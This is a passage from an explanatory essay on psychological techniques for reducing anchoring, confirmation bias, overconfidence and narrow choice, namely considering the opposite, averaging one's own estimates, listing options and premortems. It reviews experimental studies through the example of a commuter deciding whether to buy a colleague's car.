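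People seem to take some account of how informative an anchor is. In the metastudy, less informative anchors had less influence. Among the students who used their social security digits to forecast the 1996 election, those who thought the digits were informative were swayed more, but the others were still swayed. An earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson, which used similar digits as a possible price for a lottery ticket, found an effect only among students who thought the digits were uninformative. So people discount useless numbers too little, and their opinion of a number is an unreliable guide to how much it has influenced them.

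Whether to write objections to a number depends first on where it came from. Last year's performance rating is evidence about an employee, and it could be too high or too low. If the manager lists two reasons why it was too high, this year's rating will fall whether or not it was, and the manager has no grounds for expecting the new figure to be more accurate. The colleague asking £4,000 for his car knows it better than the commuter does, so his price deserves some weight, but he also gains from a higher price. She can therefore expect any error to be on the high side, and the worn tyres and overdue service are worth writing down before she makes an offer.

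## Giving reasons against one's own belief, to curb confirmation bias and overconfidence

An asking price comes from someone else, so a buyer has some reason to question it. People rarely question their own beliefs so readily. Suppose the commuter thinks her colleague's car will get through the next year without a major repair. She can treat this belief as she treated the price, by writing down why it may be wrong. In one respect this is easier, because the opposite of her belief is obvious, whereas with a price she has to decide whether to argue that it is too high or too low.

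### How a one-sided search produces both biases

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) divide a judgement into two stages. People first search their memory until they settle on an answer, then review the evidence to decide how sure they are. Once an answer looks likely during the search, they may look mainly for facts that support it, much as people do with an anchor under the selective accessibility account. When they review the evidence, they may also pass over facts that contradict the answer.

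This leads to two biases, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the odds that the car will last the year start out even, and the commuter knows five independent facts, each of which either doubles or halves those odds. If three are encouraging and two are not, the odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If she recalls only the encouraging three, she gets 8 to 1, or 89%, so she is right about which outcome is likelier but much too sure of it. If only two facts are encouraging, the odds are 1 to 2, or 33%. Recalling only those two gives her 4 to 1, or 80%, so she is also wrong about which outcome is likelier. Leaving out the contrary facts is confirmation bias, and the unwarranted certainty that results is overconfidence.

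As with an anchor, then, writing down a reason against the belief should help more than writing down another in favour.

### Which reasons improved confidence judgements

Koriat and colleagues paid 73 volunteers to answer general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, the volunteers chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. For ten more, they first listed reasons for and against each answer, which could include vague memories and gut feelings. They rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7 and spent about three minutes on each of these questions.

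The researchers measured overconfidence as average stated probability minus the percentage of correct answers. Five volunteers misused the probability scale or left gaps. Among the other 68, average confidence without reasons was 72.0% and 62.9% of answers were correct, an overconfidence of 9.1 percentage points. With reasons, confidence was 69.7% and 66.9% of answers were correct, which reduced overconfidence to 2.8 points. This reduction was statistically significant. Nearly two thirds of it came from the increase in correct answers, although that increase, taken alone, could have been due to chance. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers that people rated at 90% or more.

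An average can hide errors that cancel out, so Koriat and colleagues also calculated a calibration score. For each level of confidence, they squared the difference between the stated probability and the proportion of correct answers, then averaged the squares, giving more weight to levels that people used more often. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always said 90% and was right 75% of the time would score 0.15², or 0.0225. Writing reasons lowered the score from 0.022 to 0.005. In a separate study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had achieved a similar improvement by giving 12 people up to 11 long sessions of practice with feedback, whereas the volunteers who wrote reasons received no feedback.

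Koriat and colleagues ran a second experiment with 200 people to find out which reasons mattered. Everyone answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. For another 30, they chose an answer and, before stating their confidence, wrote one reason that supported it, one that contradicted it, or one of each.

| Reasons written | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons | Calibration score without reasons | Calibration score with reasons |
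|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One contradicting | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, as the theory predicts. This also counts against two simpler explanations of the first experiment, practice and effort. The supporting group had the same practice as the others and had to write something too, but did not improve.

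The evidence that giving a contradicting reason helps is weaker than later summaries suggest. Only the calibration score improved significantly, and the fall in overconfidence from 7.4 to 5.2 points could have been due to chance. Koriat and colleagues concluded that giving a contradicting reason helps, but that giving one supporting and one contradicting reason does not. However, the calibration score improved by 0.006 in both groups, and the researchers compared each group only with its own earlier answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a contradicting reason works better alone than alongside a supporting one.

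Koriat and colleagues had expected the group that wrote one of each to improve, but it didn't. To find out why, they asked 44 more people to write the reasons before choosing an answer, but this did not help either. They then read what people had written and found that the contradicting reason often just qualified the supporting one. For example, someone might write, "I think I read it somewhere, but I'm not certain." If they are right, a list of pros and cons may help less than a list of cons alone, because the cons may only qualify the pros.

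People also found it hard to produce contradicting reasons. Eleven of the 66 people asked for them wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The table's figures exclude these eleven, but the improvement in calibration remained significant with them included. Over ten questions in the first experiment, people gave an average of 18.3 reasons in total for answers and 13.4 against. Koriat and colleagues note that asking for the correct answer may itself have directed attention to reasons in favour.

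In the first experiment, people also gave little weight to the contrary reasons they found. Their confidence rose with the total strength of the reasons for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.56), but had no relationship with the total strength of the reasons against it (0.00). Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to look for objections lowers confidence in all answers, while people still rely on supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surest of. If so, the commuter could become about equally doubtful whether she remembers a worn tyre or a cracked engine block. She should therefore ask how serious each objection is, as well as whether she has one.

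### Later tests of confidence

Overconfidence depends strongly on how hard the questions are. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people were right 53% of the time but 68% confident on average. The gap shrank as questions became easier, and people who were right more than 80% of the time were often underconfident. In Koriat and colleagues' experiments, people answered about 64% of questions correctly on average, a level at which overconfidence is normal. If listing objections mainly lowers confidence, it would worsen underconfidence on easy questions.

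Researchers also dispute the cause of overconfidence. Juslin, Winman and Olsson list selective retrieval of supporting evidence as one of several proposed explanations, along with insufficient thought. *Known Unknowns* (2015) attributes overconfidence partly to people neglecting what they do not know. For example, the commuter may not know whether her colleague ever changed the oil. That gap should make her less sure, but it is not a reason for or against her belief, so it would not fit in any of the four boxes.

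Experiments with numerical estimates have had mixed results. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, describe a successful experiment in which Soll and Klayman asked people for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true answer. People who gave the lower and upper limits in separate steps produced better calibrated ranges than people who gave both at once, perhaps because they searched their memory once for each limit.

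Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, found that looking for objections did not reduce overconfidence. They asked 285 people to estimate facts about animals, such as the lifespan of a giant panda, and to give a 90% range for each. Only about 30% to 34% of the original ranges contained the true value. Some participants then had to assume that their estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and give a new estimate and range. Their new ranges contained the true value slightly less often.

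*On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom* (Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda, 2023) reports a smaller experiment in which people who followed the same instruction became more confident, although their final answers were no more accurate than their original ones. Confidence also rose in a group that simply answered again, so repetition was probably the cause. Neither study repeats the 1980 experiments exactly, since both used estimates instead of a choice between two answers. But they show that looking for objections doesn't reliably make people less sure of themselves.

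### Imagining that the evidence had come out the other way

People can also be one-sided about evidence that others show them. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) trace several biases to a failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs, which they say Francis Bacon first noticed. The name consider-the-opposite comes from their study.

*How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) describes an earlier experiment on people with strong views for or against the death penalty. The researchers showed them studies on whether it deters murder. Evidence for their own side strengthened their views, but so did evidence for the other side. The researchers called this biased assimilation, a form of confirmation bias in which people accept the studies they like and find fault with the rest.

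In the 1984 study, Lord and colleagues compared two remedies. They asked some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror weighing all the evidence. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study's quality the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Participants asked to be objective were as biased as those in the original experiment. Those who imagined the opposite result did not rate studies that supported their own views as better, and their views did not become more extreme.

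Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants in all. One examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality, a social version of Wason's number puzzle. In both experiments, asking participants to consider the opposite corrected the bias more than asking them to be fair.

Stafford's claim that the participants who considered the opposite "completely overcame" the bias is too strong, because a modest remaining bias could easily go undetected in groups of this size. He also takes the result as evidence that people want the truth and merely lack a method. But the request to be fair may not have changed anyone's motivation, since most participants probably thought they were already being fair. The safer conclusion is that asking people to be fair does little, much as warnings about anchoring failed.

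This instruction requires less of people than the one Koriat and colleagues used, because they only have to apply one standard to both sides, not think of a new fact against their belief. Suppose the commuter is pleased to read that 40 owners of the same model were happy with it. She can ask whether she would have trusted a survey of 40 owners who complained. If she would have called that survey too small, the one she read is also too small to reassure her.

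### Why considering the opposite might work

Most obviously, giving reasons against one's own belief may reduce bias because people think of evidence they had missed. Axt and To describe two other explanations that do not depend on the quality of that evidence. One is that people who have two answers in mind choose an answer between them. The other is that thinking about the opposite makes people feel less certain, so they answer closer to the middle of the scale. Axt and To also describe a variant of the evidence explanation, in which people judge how likely each outcome is by how easily they can imagine it.

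These explanations often predict the same result, because the opposite of a confident belief usually lies on the other side of the scale's midpoint. An experimenter could tell them apart by choosing an alternative more extreme than the original answer. Suppose the commuter thinks the car has a 60% chance of lasting the year, and someone asks her to consider why it might be 90%. If she splits the difference, she will say about 75%. If she only becomes less certain, she will move down towards 50%. If she responds to the evidence she finds, a recent engine replacement might take her to 85%, while a weak reason should leave her near 60%. The experimenter could therefore vary both the alternative and the strength of the available reasons.

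None of the experiments above did this, but some of their results bear on the question. When people listed reasons in the 1980 study, they said 50% more often and 100% less often, with little change in between, which fits a move to the middle. Their confidence did not depend on the strength of the contrary reasons, which also counts against the evidence explanation. However, people chose slightly more correct answers after listing reasons, and becoming less certain would not by itself lead them to change their choices. This is weak evidence because the increase may have been chance. In the German election study, people who argued against a high anchor gave lower estimates than those who argued against a low one. A move to the middle can close a gap but cannot reverse it, though those groups were very small.

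Axt and To also report that, in research where people explained several possible outcomes, an alternative helped only when people found it believable. This suggests that people weigh an alternative's merits before letting it affect them.

The middle of the scale is often a bad answer, so it matters which explanation is right. Someone who is 95% sure of a doubtful fact will improve by moving towards 50%. But if the commuter correctly thinks that the chance of the car catching fire is far below 1%, considering the opposite should not raise her estimate to 20%. If people simply move towards the middle, the technique will make them overestimate rare risks.

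### Averaging two estimates from the same person

Averaging two estimates can also be a deliberate method. Herzog and Hertwig ask people to assume that their first estimate is wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether those reasons imply it is too high or too low, and then make a second estimate. The final answer is the average of the two. They call this dialectical bootstrapping, after Hegel's sequence of thesis, antithesis and synthesis.

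The method relies on errors cancelling out. Averaging many people's guesses works because some are too high and others too low, and one person can get some of the same benefit by averaging two guesses with different errors. Suppose the commuter guesses that repairing her old car will cost £300, and the bill will be £400. She then considers why she might be wrong, realises she forgot the labour, and guesses £550. The average is £425, only £25 out, although her guesses were out by £100 and £150.

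Averaging in a new estimate can help even if the new estimate is worse than the original, within limits. If the original is too high by e, and the new one differs from the truth by d (negative if too low), their average differs from the truth by (e + d) / 2. This error is smaller than e when d lies between −3e and e. If the original is too low by e, d must lie between −e and 3e. The commuter's second guess will help if it falls between £300 and £700. A guess of £750 would give an average of £525, and a guess of £250 an average of £275, both £125 out. The range shrinks as the original estimate gets better, so a good estimate is easier to make worse. If she had started at £380, only a second guess between £380 and £460 would have helped.

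Herzog and Hertwig tested the method on 101 students in Basel, who guessed the dates of 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century, such as the discovery of electricity. Half then followed the instruction, while the others just guessed again. Averaging the two guesses typically reduced the error by 4.1% with the instruction and 0.3% without it, based on each student's median reduction. The two guesses fell on opposite sides of the true date in 13.6% of cases with the instruction and 7.9% without it. Of the 50 students who followed the instruction, 36 became more accurate and 12 less accurate.

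White and Antonakis reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and found that the advantage depended on how the gain was measured. Students who simply guessed again repeated their original date 20% of the time, while those who followed the instruction almost never did. A repeated date gives a gain of zero, which can make a student's median gain zero. For example, a student with gains of −10, −5, 0, 15 and 40 years on five questions has a median gain of zero but an average gain of 8 years. More than half of the students who simply guessed again had a median gain of zero.

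White and Antonakis instead compared the size of each student's typical error before and after averaging. It fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 years to about 126. In their 2013 reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig accept that the advantage depends on the measure. But they argue that the method is meant to make people change their answers, so there is no reason to prefer a measure that ignores whether they did. Still, simply guessing again and averaging reduced the typical error just as much in this experiment.

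The animal experiment also tested whether averaging the two estimates improved accuracy, and the result again depended on the calculation. Gomilsek and colleagues found no reliable advantage over guessing again when they used ordinary averages across participants. When they trimmed the highest and lowest fifths of participants, as Herzog and Hertwig had, they found a small advantage, with errors about 1.5% lower. The instruction changed accuracy for more people than guessing again did, but in both directions. By the median measure, 44% of those who followed it improved and 34% got worse, while among those who simply guessed again, 15% improved and 4% got worse.

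Other ways of producing a different second guess may work better. Gomilsek and colleagues had some participants think of two similar animals, estimate the figure for those, and work from there. With ordinary averages, this did reliably better than guessing again. Fujisaki and colleagues asked people to estimate what the general public would say. This did about as well as looking for objections in their large online experiment, and it did better and took less time in their smaller laboratory experiment. Axt and To describe experiments in which people averaged their own guess with that of an imagined person who often disagreed with them. This worked better than imagining someone who agreed. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which people gained more from averaging when they made the second guess three weeks later.

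People do not always average their guesses unless told to. Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Think Twice and Then*, found that people were more likely to combine their estimates after being told to contradict themselves. But in a laboratory experiment by Fujisaki and colleagues, people who looked for objections and then chose their own final answer were no more accurate than when they started. People using this method should therefore write down both guesses and calculate the average.

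Asking someone else would probably help more than making a second guess oneself. In the Basel experiment, averaging a student's guess with another student's reduced the error by 7.1%, compared with 4.1% when it was averaged with the student's own second guess. Gomilsek and colleagues also found that another person's estimate helped more often than one's own second estimate, whichever instruction people had followed.

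## Listing several options before choosing

People can rarely average two courses of action the way they can average two estimates. The commuter will either buy her colleague's car or not, so listing the train and the repair helps only if it changes what she chooses or how well she understands the choice.

While the car is her only idea, she faces a yes-or-no question: is the car good enough? For someone with savings and no transport, most cars are. With three options, she has to ask which is the best way of getting to work, and a car that is good enough can still come last. Companies also get stuck on yes-or-no questions. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, describes an air-conditioning manufacturer that agreed to sell another company's solar heat pump in return for developing one of its parts, a heat wheel. The manufacturer spent eight years failing to find a suitable material. Its chief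 executive never tried designing the pump without the wheel or looked for another way to heat and cool homes efficiently, and he dropped the project only when energy became cheaper. Nutt thinks the company should have asked a broader question, such as how to increase its sales.

New options also bring up criteria that people miss when they consider only their favourite. Comparing two cars won't make the commuter think about parking, since both need it. Comparing a car with the train will, and it may also make her notice that she would like to read on the way to work. Considering a different kind of option is a way to avoid the narrow thinking that made the business students overlook so many of their own objectives.

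A second option may also make her less attached to the first. If the colleague's car is her only option, a fault in it leaves her without a plan, so she has a motive to explain the fault away. She has less reason to do that if the train would also be acceptable.

Finally, having a rival option helps the commuter see which facts to look for. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) describe a scientific method called strong inference, in which researchers begin with several plausible hypotheses and then collect data that would distinguish between them. Intelligence analysts have a similar method for competing hypotheses. Comparing the yearly costs of the colleague's car and the train will help the commuter choose between them, while his careful record of oil changes is reassuring but won't help much.

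### Explaining a different outcome

The best experiments on considering alternatives are about predictions. People who explain how an outcome might happen tend to think it more likely afterwards, even when they know it was assigned arbitrarily. Psychologists call this the explanation bias. People with a favourite option probably come up with such explanations unprompted, for example when they tell friends why it will work out. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) tested whether explaining a second outcome removes the bias, and whether that outcome has to be the opposite of the first.

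In the first experiment, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. Each firefighter's file included two risky and two cautious answers from a test of risk-taking, so the files showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why risk-taking might make no difference. All the students then rated the true relationship between risk-taking and success from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive). Ratings averaged 10.12 among students who had explained the positive link, 5.87 among those who had explained the negative link, and 8.24 in a control group that had explained nothing.

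Other students explained one relationship and then a different one. Their averages were between 8.24 and 8.93 for every pair of relationships, and none differed reliably from the control group's. Explaining "no link" as the alternative worked as well as explaining the exact opposite.

These results count against two of the explanations for why considering the opposite works. If students had split the difference, those who explained "negative" and "no link" should have given lower ratings than those who explained "positive" and "no link", but the two groups' ratings were almost the same. If students had merely become unsure, they should have moved to 7, the middle of the scale, and reported less confidence. But their ratings stayed reliably above 7, and they were as confident as everyone else.

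In the second experiment, Hirt and Markman gave 548 students statistics about two invented high school football teams, Norwood and Medway, and asked them to explain a close or a convincing win by one of them. Some students then explained a second result, sometimes another win by the same team with a different margin. The researchers combined the students' predictions into one score in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring Medway. Students who explained only a convincing Medway win scored 0.40, and those who explained only a convincing Norwood win scored −0.58. Those who explained two Medway wins scored 0.10, and those who explained two Norwood wins scored −0.01. Explaining a second win by the same team therefore removed most of the bias.

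The second explanation did so without balancing what students remembered. Of the recalled facts that favoured either team, 69% favoured Medway when students had explained two Medway wins, compared with 56% when they had explained two Norwood wins. If considering alternatives worked only by bringing neglected facts to mind, these students should still have made slanted predictions. Hirt and Markman conclude that a second explanation makes people realise that the outcome is less predictable than they thought, and that people then imagine further possibilities on their own. They also say that the second explanation completely eliminated the effect of the first, which slightly overstates the result. The control group scored −0.17, and every group that explained two results leaned more towards Medway, although none of these differences was significant.

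In the third experiment, 115 baseball fans forecast the 1993 winner of a seven-team division. All except the control group first explained why the Montreal Expos might win it. Some then did the same for the St. Louis Cardinals or the Chicago Cubs, which were reasonable contenders, or for the Florida Marlins, a brand-new team that nobody expected to do well. Others picked the second team themselves.

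| Teams explained | Average chance given to the Expos | Average confidence (0 to 13) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 8.1 |
| Expos | 69% | 9.5 |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% | 7.8 |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% | 8.0 |
| Expos, then a team of their choice | 45% | 7.5 |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% | 9.2 |

Explaining a believable alternative removed the bias, but explaining the Marlins, an implausible one, neither reduced nor increased it compared with explaining only the Expos. Across all the groups that explained a second team, the less plausible fans found the second team, the higher the chance they gave the Expos.

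The fans' predicted rankings also support the idea that people go on to imagine further possibilities. Fans who explained the Cardinals or the Cubs as well as the Expos did not rank the Cardinals or the Cubs significantly higher. They did rank the Philadelphia Phillies higher, although nobody had asked them about that team, which was leading the division at the time and went on to win it. On average, they placed the Phillies about 2, compared with 3.2 among fans who had explained only the Expos. Considering an alternative can therefore help people even if they reject it, because it reminds them that the matter is open.

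These experiments give limited support for listing options. The researchers had created the bias a few minutes earlier, and the second explanation only returned people's estimates to the level of those who had explained nothing. That level could also be wrong. The control group gave the Expos a 46% chance but ranked the Phillies slightly higher, so they should have given the Phillies at least 46% too, leaving at most 8% for the other five teams. The participants were also predicting events they could not influence, and had no favourite of their own to give up.

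### Options that never reach the list

The baseball fans could see all seven teams, but someone who lists their own options may not notice what is missing. The best-known evidence on this comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches, and the one in this study showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics were shown this tree and estimated how many of 100 imagined cases of a car not starting belonged to each branch. Other mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

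As an invented example, suppose people with the full tree put 40 of the 100 cases under the three branches in question and 8 under "all other problems". Removing those branches from the diagram doesn't change how often the problems occur, so people with the shorter tree should put about 48 cases under "all other problems". If they put only 15 there, they have spread the other 33 cases over the branches they can see, and they overestimate how often the battery, for example, is at fault. Fischhoff and colleagues found this kind of error, even among people who worked on cars for a living, and described people as "quite insensitive to what had been left out".

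*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible reasons why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. The missing causes may simply not come to mind. The categories may be ambiguous, so that people file a missing cause under a branch that is still there. Or people may trust the diagram and assume it includes everything important. The last reason should matter less when people write the list themselves, since they know how little work went into it. But the first may matter more, because a cause they didn't think of when writing the list is unlikely to come to mind when they read it.

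A list of three options can therefore feel complete when it is not. The commuter could write down the car, the train and the repair without thinking of asking a neighbour for a lift or working from home on some days. Before showing her list to someone else, she could ask how they would get to work in her place, because they will probably overlook different options.

### Whether decisions with more options turn out better

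Nutt's study is the main evidence from real organisations. Over two decades, he interviewed decision-makers to reconstruct 356 decisions at medium-sized to large organisations in the United States and Canada. The decisions included equipment purchases, mergers, new products and personnel policies. He counted a decision as successful if it was still in use two years later. Managers developed several options in fewer than a fifth of the decisions, and 70% of those succeeded, compared with 56% of the rest.

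The gap is unlikely to be pure luck, but its size is uncertain. With about 70 decisions in the smaller group, a rough calculation gives a plausible range of 2 to 26 percentage points. It is harder to tell whether the options caused the gap.

Managers who listed several options also tended to do other things differently. In 223 of the 356 cases, managers started from a ready-made idea, or from a diagnosis of a problem that pointed straight to a solution, and did not look for others. When they started from an idea, 56% of the decisions lasted two years, compared with 70% when they started by setting an objective, such as a target for cutting costs. The figures for one option and several options were also 56% and 70%, and many of the same decisions must be in both comparisons. The apparent benefit of listing several options could come from having a clear objective, or from working for a boss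 who allows time to set one. Managers who know that a project collapsed may also remember the decision as more rushed than it was.

Nutt's measure of success raises another doubt, because a merger counted as a success if the companies completed it, whether or not it made them money. He favors developing several options partly because comparing them with the preferred action can "demonstrate its merits". If that is how the options helped, they may have persuaded colleagues to accept a decision without improving it. Even alternatives that nobody took seriously could persuade colleagues in this way.

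Nutt's figures are still useful as a description of what managers do. Managers told him that they felt pressure to look decisive and that copying someone else's solution seemed pragmatic. In nine decisions, managers searched the market repeatedly and used what they learned in one round to set the requirements for the next. All nine were still in use after two years, but nine cases are too few to say much about the method.

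An experiment can rule out differences between careful and careless managers as an explanation. In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010) had 33 people who were not professional designers create a web advertisement for a magazine. Everyone made five drafts and a final version, with the same time for each and the same amount of written feedback. Seventeen people worked in series, receiving feedback after every draft. The other sixteen worked in parallel, making three drafts before they saw any feedback, and then two more.

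The researchers ran the final advertisements on the social network MySpace for 15 days. The parallel group's advertisements received 445 clicks per million showings, and the serial group's received 398. Four of the magazine's editors and three advertising professionals, who didn't know which group had made each advertisement, gave the parallel group an average of 24.4 points out of 50 and the serial group 21.7. Both differences are very close to the threshold of statistical significance. In analyzing the ratings, the researchers also treated each judge's score for each advertisement as a separate observation, although only 33 people had designed the advertisements, which makes the result look firmer than it is. With groups this small, a couple of talented people in one group could produce such a gap.

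Both groups made five drafts, but only the parallel group had several ideas in front of them before anyone criticised one. People in the serial group tended to respond to feedback by improving the draft they had just made. One of them told the interviewer, "I pretty much stuck with the same idea." Independent raters also found the serial group's drafts more alike. But people with more varied drafts did not produce better final advertisements, so variety may not be the reason for the parallel group's success. Dow and colleagues suggest that seeing feedback on several drafts together makes it easier to work out the general principles behind the feedback.

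The interviews fit the idea that alternatives reduce attachment. Eight of the 17 people in the serial group described the feedback as negative, compared with none of the 16 in the parallel group, although the researchers chose both groups' comments from the same list of neutrally worded statements. Dow and colleagues think that people with only one design take criticism of it as a rebuke. The parallel group's confidence in their ability to design advertisements also rose more, by 2.5 points on a 20-point scale compared with 0.4 for the serial group.

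*Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* reports a similar advantage for parallel work among people designing physical objects. In a survey afterwards, participants seemed largely unaware of the benefits, so asking people is probably a poor way to find out whether listing options was worthwhile.

### When the first idea is the best one

The case for listing several options assumes that the later ones are worth having, but in some settings they tend to be worse. In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) had experienced handball players look at a game situation, name the first thing they would do, list other possibilities, and then pick the best. The first options tended to be better than the later ones. Johnson and Raab proposed that experienced people in familiar situations follow a simple rule of taking the first option that comes to mind. In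 *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies*, Raab and Johnson (2007) followed this up with a two-year study of handball players of different skill levels.

The usual explanation is that an experienced player's memory produces options roughly in order of how well they suit the situation. If so, each further option is likely to be a poorer match, and listing more of them gives the player more chances to choose a bad one.

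But even if the first option is usually the best, a list may be worth making. Suppose a player's first idea is the best available 60% of the time. Listing three options that include the best one helps only if the player then picks the best one more than 60% of the time. Whether a list helps therefore depends on how well people can compare the options. A handball player with a defender closing in can hardly compare them at all, but the commuter has days to do it and can ask for quotes.

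Chess is a good test because computers can score every move. In an experiment by Medvegy and colleagues, 34 players at a European university championship generated about three moves per position, and the quality fell from the first move to the second and from the second to the third. Time pressure did not make the strongest players' moves worse. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 mostly weaker players, who had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add other candidates, and four minutes to settle on the best. The players kept their first move in only 37% of cases, and it was not reliably better than the moves they thought of later.

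Raab and colleagues conclude that taking the first option becomes reliable only at higher levels of expertise. But some of their results fit the theory poorly. They had predicted that stronger players would generate fewer options, but stronger players generated more. They also say that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, although experts rated the moves at 2.32 on average under time pressure and 2.93 without it. The study used only four positions, and its players took part online, so the researchers could only ask them not to use a chess program.

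A first idea therefore deserves trust when the person has made many similar decisions, has found out soon afterwards how they went, and has little time to compare options. A mechanic who hears a familiar rattle meets these conditions, but the commuter doesn't, because she has bought perhaps three cars in her life. Her first idea also came from a colleague with a car to sell, rather than from experience.

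### Token alternatives and near-copies

The easiest way to satisfy a demand for three options is to add two that nobody would choose. The commuter could write "buy a new sports car" and "walk 15 miles" beside the colleague's car, which would then look like the only sensible choice. Like the Florida Marlins in Hirt and Markman's study, these options are implausible, and the study's results suggest that they would not change her belief in the favourite. A manager who sees three options on a form may be misled more than she is, because he or she will reasonably assume that somebody considered three. A required field, or a workshop like the one where Borowa and colleagues taught architects to list options, can ensure that people list alternatives, but not that anyone would accept them.

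She can check for this by imagining that the colleague has just sold his car to someone else. Whatever she would do next is a real alternative. If none of the other options on her list would work, the list is incomplete.

Near-copies are harder to spot, because each is a good option. The commuter, already set on her colleague's car, might add the same model from a dealer and a slightly newer one from an online advertisement. In the football experiment a near-copy was enough to correct people's predictions, and these two cars may well make her less sure that her colleague's is the one to buy. She could also use them to check whether his price is fair. But the football students only had to judge which of a fixed set of results was most likely. The commuter has to find the best option, and if that is the train, she won't find it by adding more cars to her list.

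Near-copies can also bias the comparison. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch of the fault tree to be more important when they saw it split in two. Similarly, Benartzi and Thaler found in 2001 that people put more of their retirement savings into shares when more of the funds on offer were share funds. So a list with three cars and one train could make driving seem the natural choice just because it takes up more lines.

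Nutt advises beginning with an objective. If the commuter writes "get to work by nine for under £250 a month", the train and a lift from a neighbour are as obvious as a car, whereas "replace the car" rules them out. She should also collect her options before examining any of them closely, since the designers who got feedback on each draft straight away kept returning to the same idea.

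## Imagining that the plan has failed, to find its risks

Once the commuter has some real alternatives and is leaning towards her colleague's car, she still has to work out what could go wrong with it. She can do this with a premortem, in which people assume that the plan has already failed and write down why. When people who like a plan are only asked "What might go wrong?", they tend to answer briefly. They expect the plan to work, so they think of a flat battery and a parking fine, then stop.

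The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method for project teams. He named it after the post-mortem, which can establish why a patient died but comes too late to help them. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) recommends doing the equivalent at the start of a project, when the team can still improve it.

### The procedure

The session follows a briefing because the team must already know the plan. The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. In the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, an American handout that follows Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and sees a disaster so embarrassing that the team members no longer speak to each other. The crystal ball doesn't show what caused the disaster.

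Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. Klein especially wants the reasons that people would normally keep to themselves "for fear of being impolitic". In one session at a very large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest faded when the chief executive retired.

Writing in silence also stops the first speaker from setting the topic for everyone else. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which people brainstorming in groups produced fewer distinct ideas than people brainstorming alone.

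Next, each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they go round the room until every reason is recorded. Klein doesn't say why the manager goes first, but the others probably find it easier to criticise a plan after the person responsible for it has done so. Afterwards the manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan. In the 2003 version, the team deals with the two or three most worrying items first and meets again about the rest. It then rereads the list every three or four months to check whether any of the problems are starting to appear. The session takes about an hour.

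The commuter can do most of this alone. She imagines that it is next December and that she has just sold the car for scrap. She writes that the bodywork had rusted through where she never looked, that the timing belt snapped because nobody knew how old it was, and that the insurance cost twice what she had assumed. The insurance is a drawback rather than a risk, because she can get a quote today. A premortem turns up both, so someone has to sort them afterwards. Klein's procedure also doesn't include estimating how likely each failure is, so a long list need not change anyone's forecast.

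### Two explanations of why it might work

*Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* (2015) suggests that a premortem frees people's imagination and makes their doubts legitimate. The first effect would occur within a person and the second between people.

Treating the failure as certain may help people imagine its causes. Someone who considers whether a plan might fail can decide that it probably won't, and stop there. Klein thinks most people do something like this without noticing, because they assume the plan will work. When they take the failure as given, they only have to find its cause. According to the website Farnam Street, the organisational theorist Karl Weick also argued that people find it much easier to imagine the detailed causes of one outcome than to explain several possible outcomes.

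Explanation bias should affect premortems too. In Hirt and Markman's experiments, people who explained why a team might win came to think a win more likely, so people who explain a plan's imagined failure should come to think failure more likely. A premortem uses this bias to counter optimism, but confidence will probably fall whether or not the reasons people give are any good.

The other explanation is that people in meetings keep quiet because criticism seems disloyal. In a premortem, whoever names a flaw is only following instructions. Klein describes a project to give military planners new algorithms for air campaigns. One team member said nothing during a long opening meeting, but in the premortem he pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on certain laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention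 it.

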